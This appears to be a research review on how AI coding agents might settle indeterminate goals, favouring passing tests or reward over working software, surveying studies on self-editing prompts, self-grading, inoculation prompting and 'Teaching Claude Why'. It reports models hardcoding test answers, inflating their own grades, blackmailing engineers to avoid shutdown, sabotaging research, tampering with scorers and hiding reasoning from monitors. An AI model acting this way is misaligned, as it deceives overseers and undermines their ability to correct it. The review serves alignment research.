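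Small things could presumably sway the agent's answer. It has read a great deal of human writing in which tests exist to catch faults, and that reading favours working software as the goal. The instruction "make the tests pass" in a prompt favours passing the tests. If the agent imagines a customer whose parcel is late, it will think about what tests are for, but if it imagines a training run with a faulty test, it will think about reward.

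We also can't rely on the wording of the goal it settles on. Kokotajlo expects that training may keep a goal's wording but stretch its meaning until it no longer conflicts with getting reward. An AI whose guidelines require honesty might come to count a misleading but literally true statement as honest. Similarly, the coding agent could conclude that it wants "working software" and count anything that passes its tests as working.

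### Testing whether models reconsider their plans

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) had already given a reason to expect this kind of questioning from agents that handle long tasks. It treats a plan as a stack, with the most general aim at the top and the current action at the bottom. The coding agent's stack might run from following the user's instructions, through fixing the delivery dates and making the tests pass, down to rewriting the code that counts weekends. The agent *steps back* when it abandons the lower items and plans again from a higher one.

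Under Lucassen and colleagues' rule, *counterfactual priority change* (CPC), an agent should step back if planning again from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon. Following the rule literally would require rebuilding the plan from every level before each action, which is too slow, so they expect capable agents to approximate it.

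The rule also applies to the agent's highest-level aims. Suppose the agent would give up "follow the user's instructions" if it examined that aim. Examining it would then change what the agent does next, so under the rule the agent should examine it. An agent is more likely to give up such an aim if it steps back when the rule requires it, and if its high-level preferences are unstable, meaning that it would change them on inspection.

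If the goal is indeterminate, the rule may not give a definite instruction. Suppose the coding agent is repairing the calculation. If it reconsidered its goal, it would continue the repair if it settled on working software, but hardcode the answers if it settled on passing tests. Whether it should reconsider depends on which goal it would settle on, and there may be no fact about that yet.

Lucassen and colleagues looked for both risk factors in OpenAI models. To study stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. GPT-4 then marked where the method changed in each solution, with 98.5 per cent accuracy on examples with known answers. The researchers also cut each solution off at many points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the CPC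 rule perfectly would answer yes where it had switched and no everywhere else. GPT-4 answered yes markedly more often just before the switch, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

This is fairly weak evidence. Other wordings of the question gave significantly different answers, and the researchers chose one arbitrarily. They also write that they used only equations that don't factor, but both equations in the solutions they print can be factored. For example, 5x² − 50x + 125 factors as 5(x − 5)². So in at least some cases, the models didn't need to switch.

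A simpler test of replanning used three levers whose rewards varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. The models had to find the best lever and keep pulling it, but none did so reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and none of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o was consistently ahead of the others. There was no obvious trend with scale.

Lucassen and colleagues used the card game Dominion to test for unstable preferences. They drew six cards at random, asked GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 which card of each pair it would rather have, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They then asked the model whether it wanted to remove the cycle. Across 50 draws, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and always chose to remove them under all six wordings of the question, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so. They can't say whether having fewer cycles is good news, because more capable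 models may be approaching stable preferences that still let people correct the models, or ones that don't.

A model's aim of removing a cycle from its preferences also doesn't determine which preferences it will end up with. Suppose the coding agent prefers repairing the function to admitting failure, admitting failure to hardcoding, and hardcoding to repairing. It can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

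| Preference the agent reverses | What it likes best afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hardcoding over repairing | Repairing |
| Repairing over admitting failure | Admitting failure |
| Admitting failure over hardcoding | Hardcoding |

A Dominion player can use the aim of winning to tell which preference was mistaken, but an agent trying to work out its own aim can't check its preferences this way.

The models in these tests are now several generations old. In September 2025, Herd knew of no other experiment that addressed the risk directly, and he pointed out that even this one didn't ask models about their top-level goals. No replication on newer models seems to have appeared since.

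### Whether a model can drop what training gave it

One reader of Herd's essay distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can ask whether they want to get thirsty, but they can't decide not to get thirsty. Similarly, a language model can reason about the fact that it predicts tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, but it can't stop predicting them. The reader granted that following instructions isn't quite as mechanical, but found it hard to imagine a model reasoning its way out of a habit that developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to train.

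Herd answered with the example of hunger strikers, who stay hungry but have reasoned their way to a goal that overrides hunger. Some have died for it. He thinks a model could likewise adopt an explicit goal that conflicts with the goals implicit in its weights. The example shows that a drive can persist without controlling what someone does. But hunger strikers have strong political or moral commitments that compete with their hunger, and a model with one dominant habit may have nothing comparable.

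The reader's objection is strongest when the conclusion requires the model to give something up. The coding agent doesn't have to, because both of its conclusions fit every habit it has. It can adopt either and go on following instructions and passing tests until they conflict in some case. Herd moved partly towards this view, and in many places changed his wording from "changing" goals to "re-interpreting" them.

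### Whether training would prevent it

An agent that changes its goal halfway through a task usually fails the task, so training penalises whatever led to the change. Herd accepts this but expects the penalty to be barely sufficient, because it is applied less often as the changes become rarer. If the agent changes its goal in one task out of ten, training penalises the change about 1,000 times in 10,000 tasks. Once the rate has fallen to one in 10,000, training penalises it only about once in the same number of tasks. At that rate, the agent would still change its goal about 100 times over a million tasks after release, and more often if something in its new surroundings prompted it to ask what its goal is. If it can save its conclusion to memory, one change may be enough to affect its later tasks.

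The same training also rewards agents for working out what a request really means and for moving between goals and subgoals. And it teaches them to keep pursuing their current goal, which doesn't help if that goal is bad. In Herd's example, SuperClaude asks its question after finishing the work, when it can change its mind without losing any reward.

Developers could deliberately provoke such reasoning during training and penalise it. They could also have another model read the agent's reasoning and block changes to its goals or memory. Herd thinks both methods might delay the problem, which could be valuable if the agent helped to solve alignment in the meantime. But he doubts that companies racing each other would apply them thoroughly. The companies would want an agent that reasons very well about everything except itself, and a capable agent might learn to keep forbidden reasoning out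 of the text that the monitor reads.

Good values might lead a model to choose good goals, though Herd counts them as one influence among several. People's values usually survive reflection, but he credits this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which language models lack.

### Whether a stated goal affects behaviour

A model might write "my goal is passing tests" and then behave exactly as before. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the written reasoning of four models in a scenario where they could blackmail someone. The researchers removed sentences, had the model continue without them, and measured how much its final decision changed. Removing statements of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations, had almost no effect on the probabilities of the decision (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001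 to 0.003). These statements were also the easiest kind of sentence to get rid of. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect on the decision.

By contrast, *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, found that agents' answers about their goal generally matched their behaviour. The study gave agents a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts), had them work through long simulations, some over 140,000 tokens, and then asked them what their goal was. When agents had spent longer on an instrumental goal, both their answers and their actions drifted further from the original one.

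The two results are compatible, because a description of a goal can be accurate without causing anything. The drift is also relevant to the coding agent, since making tests pass starts out as an instrumental goal. An agent that has worked on passing tests for long enough may correctly report that as its goal without having reflected.

To assess Herd's scenario, we need to know whether the agent's conclusion about its goal changes what it does next. Researchers could put "my goal is passing tests" into the memory of half the copies of a coding agent and "my goal is working software" into the memory of the rest, then compare how often each group hardcodes answers. If the groups behaved alike, the agent's reflections would matter much less than Herd fears.

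### Whether the model could leave the question open

The agent could also decide that it has no top-level goal and doesn't need one, and carry on with whatever task it receives. Herd thinks this is plausible but unlikely to last. Sooner or later its task will be to pursue some goal as well as possible, and it may realise that this requires making the goal permanent. His list of possible failures includes an agent that becomes unreasonably devoted to finishing a research report. I find this step less convincing than the others, because an agent that understands requests well enough to be useful should also understand that nobody who asks for a report wants permanent devotion to it.

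Herd expects an agent to protect its goals once it has firm beliefs about what they are, for the reasons Omohundro gave. He compares this to a liquid turning solid. He used to hope that an agent would freeze the goals its developers had stated. He now thinks it would first want to be sure which of its goals mattered most, and so would start the inquiry he is worried about.

Herd offers some anecdotes, which he says aren't data. In early 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o accidentally drew it into conversations in which it claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of surviving. In mid-March, a LessWrong moderator reported receiving 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by these conversations or something similar. Role-playing probably explains much of the model's behavior, and it seemed to be reasoning about itself in general rather than its goals in particular. Herd also led Claude Opus 4.1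 through his argument in a single long session. The model produced many of the steps itself, though only with substantial prodding, and more or less spontaneously expressed an interest in preventing its alignment from shifting.

### Different goals in different contexts

What reflection can settle also depends on the goals the model starts with. Kokotajlo's 2025 forecast describes two ways a hypothetical future system, Agent-3, might combine several goals. In a *weighted compromise*, it trades the goals off against each other in every situation, like the tank agent that puts weight *w* on the water. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and another when it doesn't.

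For example, Agent-3 might think of itself as always following its written guidelines. In 95 per cent of situations, it would have persuaded itself that the best way to follow them is to do whatever earns reward. In the other 5 per cent, the guidelines would be so explicit that it obeys them even when that earns less reward. Kokotajlo gives an 80 per cent chance that if-else compromises will feature prominently in such a system's goals, and a 40 per cent chance that weighted compromises will.

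*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also allows for goals that vary in this way. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, and measures this separately for each kind of input. A model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Because a reward-seeker usually behaves just like a model that wants what its developers want, the paper tests for reward-seeking by changing what the model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes to match.

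Suppose the coding agent has a definite goal in each of two settings: working software when it is talking to a person, and passing tests when it works unattended. If it considers what its goal is during a chat, it will probably answer "working software", and during an unattended job it may well answer "passing tests". Either way, it would discover its goal in one context and could mistake it for its goal in all of them. If it saves the answer to a memory that all its tasks share, that answer may replace the goal it had in the other context.

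The agent might also notice that it is missing opportunities. Kokotajlo observes that agents with context-dependent goals can often gain by changing themselves to pursue a weighted compromise instead. Suppose it faces these choices:

| Setting | Plan | Value in working software | Value in passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A | 10 | 0 |
| Chat | B | 9 | 8 |
| Unattended | C | 0 | 10 |
| Unattended | D | 8 | 9 |

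It now chooses A in the chat and C when unattended, which scores a total of 10 on each goal. B and D would score 17 on each. If each goal also covers outcomes in the other setting, merging them scores higher on both. But the agent would choose B and D with any weight on working software between 1/9 and 8/9, so the gain doesn't determine which weight it should adopt. The weight can still affect later choices. If repairing a function and hardcoding its answers have the same payoffs as heating the water and warming the probe, an agent that settled on a weight of 0.15 would hardcode the answers, and one that settled on 0.5 would repair the function.

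Some situations may fit neither condition. For example, if another AI system gives the coding agent its instructions in a chat and no person will read the result, it may be indeterminate which of the two goals applies. Reflection could make the goal definite in that situation without changing it in others.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* treats an AI's motivations as *cognitive patterns*, parts of its processing that influence what it does. The actions a pattern causes affect the reward, and the reward determines which patterns training strengthens and therefore which ones still have influence after release. To predict an AI's motivations, we ask which patterns would cause the actions in training that best preserve those patterns.

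*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares fitness-seekers with the schemers and kludges described earlier. One of the motives in a kludge might be a habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Redwood suggests that fitness-seeking may be easier to learn than scheming, because a schemer has to keep reasoning that reward serves its long-term aim, and training might gradually remove that reasoning if it never changes what the agent does.

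A coding agent that wants working software is at a disadvantage in training whenever hardcoding test answers gets more reward. Developers can reduce this disadvantage with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the tests. An agent with good motives can then exploit them too without acting against anyone's wishes.

| Motivation | Why the agent makes tests pass | What reflection could still settle |
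|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Passing earns reward | What counts as success when nobody is giving rewards |
| Scheming | Reward leads to influence later | Little, since it already has a definite aim |
| Kludge | Several habits recommend it | What the habits have in common, and which prevails |

An agent that wants reward on its current task has a signal goal, but that goal may not be fully definite. Redwood Research thinks it is unclear what such an agent would do after release, when there may be no reward to pursue. It might act as though it were still in training, in case it is. It may also be unclear whether the agent wants the reward for the whole task or only whatever reinforces its present action. Both goals lead to the same behaviour when a single reward arrives at the end of each task, as is standard for language models. Redwood thinks an agent that cared only about reinforcing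 its present action might be less likely to seize power, because it could hardly do so in one action. How the agent resolved this ambiguity could therefore affect how dangerous it was, even if it never came to care about working software.

Reflection could change kludges the most. Redwood suspects that kludges are less dangerous than fitness-seekers because they are less ambitious and are coherent only in familiar circumstances. But Herd's list of conclusions includes the idea that an agent's habits imply different goals in different contexts and that it should perhaps integrate them into one. A coding agent that did this might describe its habits as ways of helping users or of getting tests to pass. Either description would turn its local habits into an aim that it could pursue in unfamiliar circumstances.

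The behavioral selection model doesn't predict which description the agent would choose, because it omits reflection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that culture explains a huge amount of human motivation, and predicts something similar in AI systems once they can communicate, remember and control their own learning more effectively. A conclusion could then spread for reasons unrelated to the original training. If one copy of the coding agent wrote "the job is done when the tests pass" in a shared memory, and the note saved the other copies time, they might all start following it.

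## Experiments on language models that revise or grade themselves

SuperClaude, the imaginary agent in Herd's essay, could save a note to carry a conclusion about its goal into later tasks. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six real models do something similar by rewriting their own system prompts. Other researchers have let models set their own rewards, or have changed what a model learns about the reasons for its behaviour. None of these experiments makes a model reflect on its goal and then choose between an outcome and the signal for that outcome, so we have to combine results from tests of different parts of the question.

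### Six models that edited their own prompts

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself and judged the results. It could then adopt the draft and repeat the process, or declare that no further change would help. Nearly all runs had a limit of 20 versions.

Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions. One gave the model no goal and let it do what it liked with the tools, including nothing. The other two were to make itself happier and to make itself better, and the model could decide what "happier" and "better" meant. The table gives the number of runs in which each model declared itself finished.

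| Model | No goal | Be happier | Be better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 7 | 31 of 54 |

Stroganov concludes that whether a model stops depends mainly on which model it is. That is clearly right for the two Claude models, which always stopped, usually within three versions. But the other four models stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when they were trying to be happier and 1 of 12 when they were trying to be better. The instruction seems to matter a lot for these four, although each had only three runs per instruction, and a technical limit ended all three of Grok-4's attempts to be better.

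The models that kept revising their prompts did so in different ways. One GPT-4o run reached version 101 without stopping, mostly replacing words while the prompt stayed about the same length. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. In one of its attempts to be happier, Gemini-3 Pro named itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow and renamed itself the Gardener. It made this change three times in 20 versions.

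An agent with an open goal could cycle like this if each goal it adopted gave it grounds for rejecting that goal. A simpler possible explanation of Gemini's behaviour is that it habitually wrote something new whenever someone asked for an improvement.

The values the models wrote down varied less than their stopping points. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. No model wrote a value that favoured deception or seeking power. The wording was not entirely stable, though. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after using it.

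Stroganov also asked five of the models what they valued, without giving them a prompt or editing tools. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled the other models' answers, by 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the models were mostly writing down what they would have said anyway. If so, the editing did more to reveal how the models already described themselves than to settle anything, and we don't know how those descriptions relate to their goals.

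### Whether the edits changed the answers

To find out whether the edits in the "be better" runs improved anything, Stroganov took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under an older prompt and its replacement. The same model then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

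| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. Only six comparisons tested their later edits, which were judged better in two, worse in two and received no verdict in two. Across all five models, a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons.

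GPT-5.1's edits appear to have made it worse, which Stroganov attributes to its long, heavily structured prompts. However, the evidence is thin. GPT-5.1's 11 consistent verdicts split 8 to 3, and 11 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 23 per cent of the time.

None of GPT-4o's 20 verdicts were consistent. A judge that picked at random would agree with itself about half the time, giving about ten consistent verdicts, so GPT-4o must have been following the order of the answers. A judge like that would also miss a real improvement. The audit therefore shows that GPT-4o couldn't recognise any benefit from its edits, but it would take a different judge to determine whether there was one.

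The models were also careless about evidence. In 631 notes and explanations from the "be better" runs, they never considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, and they never repeated a test to check. An agent that chose a permanent goal this way could base its choice on one conversation.

### Why stable wording doesn't show a stable goal

Editing a system prompt does not change the model's weights. Since the same weights produced every version in a run, we should expect the same words to recur, whether the goal in the weights was definite or indeterminate, and whether it concerned an outcome or a signal.

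The coding agent from the previous section, for example, could write "I value honest, working software" in both version 1 and version 20, even if it counts any code that passes its tests as working. If its goal is indeterminate between writing software that works and writing code that passes its tests, the sentence doesn't settle the goal, because it doesn't specify what counts as working.

The words of a prompt may also have little effect on what the model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Its own tests showed no loss after the last cut, from 50 words to eight. Those eight words may convey a great deal, which was Sonnet's interpretation, but it is at least as likely that the weights were already producing the behaviour and the other 42 words had never mattered.

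Models also sometimes misread their own prompts. In one test conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that its prompt mentioned "sycophancy" several times. The copy testing it replied that the word wasn't there, and Opus admitted to making the criticism up. If a model can be wrong about a page of text in front of it, we shouldn't rely much on its reports about a goal that it has to infer from its own habits.

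Stroganov's runs test self-modification, but they can't show whether reflection discovered a goal or left it indeterminate, which are two of the four possible results. The main rival explanation is that the models described themselves as honest and curious because developers had trained them to.

### Models that set their own grades

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied behaviour rather than descriptions. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions.

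| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade condition, the model gets the most reward by always giving itself the highest grade. Suppose honest grades would give it at most 0.2 per answer, while it can always give itself 1. Giving itself 1 then yields at least 0.8 more reward at every step, however heavily it discounts the future, because inflating one grade doesn't stop it from inflating the next. Africa and Ting prove that inflating grades is optimal on any task where honest work would receive less than the maximum.

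The models learned to inflate their own grades. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, against about 0.20 in the Control condition. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

In the Honest condition, where the grade no longer determined the reward, the gap was about 0.55 for summaries and near zero or negative for the other two tasks. The incentive therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 gap for summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but some of it may come from how summaries were scored. They used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that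 graded it 0.75 would look overconfident even if its grade were accurate.

The fall in accuracy needs no special explanation either. Nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewarded accurate answers, so nothing kept them accurate.

The reward in the Selfgrade condition clearly favoured the signal, so this experiment doesn't test how an indeterminate goal settles. Training may have replaced whatever aim the models started with, or it may only have given them a habit of writing high grades. To distinguish these explanations, someone could use the test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and tell a model that had already learned to inflate its grades that an outside grader now determined its reward. If the inflation were only a habit, it would continue until further training removed it. Africa and Ting didn't run this test. Their Honest models were separate copies trained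 under the honest rule from the start.

Larger agents have shown a more deliberate interest in their scores. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by AI agents on an outside company. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

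### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If a model learns to tamper because of a flawed reward, developers can still use inoculation prompting to influence what else it learns from that training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use training prompts that explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, which goes further than permitting it.

Suppose the training data for the coding agent contain many solutions with hardcoded answers. Normally each prompt would ask for a working function, so the agent would learn to respond to such requests by hardcoding. With inoculation, each prompt instead asks for code that passes the supplied tests and fails on everything else, so the same solutions become examples of following instructions. When the developers return to ordinary requests after training, the agent should hardcode less.

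Wichers and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt works better if it strongly elicits the bad behaviour before training. A simple calculation suggests that this is because an inoculated example teaches the agent little when the agent would probably have done the same thing anyway. In the simplest models of this kind of training, the size of each correction is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave to the example. If the agent hardcodes 90 per cent of the time when asked to, the correction is proportional to 0.1. If it hardcodes 5 per cent of the time when asked for a real repair, the correction is proportional to 0.95, more than nine times as large.

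This account leaves open whether the agent understands why it is hardcoding. It could be a complete explanation, in which case inoculation would be evidence about the size of corrections and not about how the agent interprets its reward.

The benefit also extends beyond the behaviour in the training data. Models that learn one narrow kind of harmful behaviour sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that inoculates the model in an earlier stage of training, before it learns to give risky advice. One such model had a misalignment rate of 0.21 on questions like those in its training and 0.17 on different ones, compared with 0.49 and 0.41 without the earlier stage. Ordinary inoculation prompting beat every version of the new method on questions like those in training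 and did about equally well on the others.

But some prompts may still elicit the behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the inoculation prompt, or even a paraphrase of it, can bring the harmful behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common remedies can hide misalignment that triggers of this kind still bring out. Inoculation may leave a model with what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which it behaves well under ordinary prompts and badly under prompts like the ones in its training.

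That is a serious alternative to the view that inoculation protects the model's goal from replacement. Understanding may still play a role, since a paraphrase would be unlikely to work as a trigger if the model had learned only the exact words. A useful test for the coding agent would be a prompt that permits hardcoding for an unfamiliar reason. The agent would hardcode if it had learned to do so whenever it has permission, but might not if it had learned to do so only in response to a certain type of sentence.

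### Giving two reasons for the same behaviour

An experiment with cheese preferences separates behaviour from its explanation more cleanly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave two copies of a model different documents to read, then trained both to express the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other's by affordability. After training, the first copy favoured pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

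This closely resembles the tank problem. A liking for cream cheese fits both explanations, just as every training episode fits both a goal about the water and a goal about the thermometer. The explanation the model read beforehand determined how the model extended the preference to new cases. This is the best evidence in this section that something other than behaviour can settle an open goal. However, the developers chose the explanation, and the model did no reflecting of its own.

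The team's other results count against the possibility that the first copy absorbed pro-American values from its training documents and that the cheese was irrelevant. The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and training data in which the two merely appeared together did not have the same effect.

The same method reduced harmful behaviour in tests where an agent learns that someone is about to shut it down. The misalignment rate fell from 54 to 7 per cent for one model and from 68 to 5 per cent for another. Models that learned only rules tended to reinterpret them, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The Decoder also reports that the team hadn't tested whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

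### Teaching reasons to Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct a similar fault in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

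The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, adding instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values. They removed the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the second it usually explained its reasons. Training on the second set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

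A much smaller set of examples, in which the user faced a dilemma and Claude only gave advice, did equally well. Each example went through several rounds of drafting, and in the last round Claude rewrote its answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Training on examples without that final rewrite gave a misbehaviour rate of 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on scenarios like the test.

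In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Few of the stories related to blackmail, and many described difficult conversations.

What these results show about goals depends on why Claude originally misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues think its earlier safety training, which was mostly chat, didn't cover situations where it acted on its own, so it fell back on what it had absorbed from fiction about how AIs behave. If that is right, training had left Claude's goal open in these situations and the new data settled it. Alternatively, Claude already had a definite tendency to misbehave when it acted as an agent, and the new data replaced it. To tell which, we would need to know whether the original 22 per cent rate shifted with irrelevant details. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI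 in the scenario had a name other than Claude, but that might point to an open goal or to a definite one that belongs to the character called Claude.

It is also uncertain whether the reasons caused the improvement. The rewritten answers were better overall as well as better argued, so removing the rewriting step removed both advantages. The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is stronger evidence, because the AI acted well in both sets, but the added instructions may have changed other things besides the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also mention that misbehaviour falls further if developers put an instruction to be ruthless in front of exemplary responses during training. This fits the arithmetic of inoculation, because the instruction makes those responses less likely, so each one produces a larger correction.

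None of these experiments tested tampering. The researchers explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage it. The coding agent might read every document about honesty and still learn to hardcode if hardcoding kept earning reward.

### How far the lessons carry

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, training on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AIs made no substantial difference.

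Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because their reinforcement learning environments, which were aimed at harmlessness, rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described. Later training that rewards something else may overwrite the effect of an explanation. If so, an explanation can settle a goal that the rewards leave open, but its effect won't last long under rewards that favour a different goal.

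Anthropic's interpretability team has since written that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is consistent with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most direct training generalised least. But it should make us doubt that a low rate of blackmail in three fictional scenarios predicts what a model will do about a faulty test suite.

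A model's account of its values may be just as narrow. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. A model that reflected on its goal could reach one conclusion as Claude and another as itself, and it isn't obvious which conclusion would guide its actions.

### Putting reflection and choice in one experiment

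The missing experiment would combine Stroganov's editing tools with a choice between achieving an outcome and producing the signal that usually indicates it. Researchers could train a coding agent on tests that are always thorough, so that its rewards would be consistent with either goal, writing working software or passing tests. Some copies of the agent would then write down what they are trying to achieve. Finally, every copy would repair the delivery-date function, with two weak tests that it could pass by hardcoding the answers.

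| Group | Did it reflect? | Prompt during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The one it wrote |
| 2 | No | One that a copy in group 1 wrote |
| 3 | Yes | Empty |
| 4 | No | Empty |

If groups 1 and 2 behaved alike, that would suggest the text caused their behavior, and reflection mattered only because it determined which text they had. Group 3 should behave like group 4, since its weights never changed and it no longer has its notes. A fifth group could be trained on its own conclusions and then attempt the repair with an empty prompt. If those copies hardcoded more or less than group 4, their reflections would have changed the weights in a way that affects hardcoding.

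Researchers couldn't rely on the written reasoning to show what happened in between. Lindsey notes that recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A copy might settle on the goal of passing the tests without writing this down, and then write that it wants working software. The repair would expose this if the copy believed nobody was checking.
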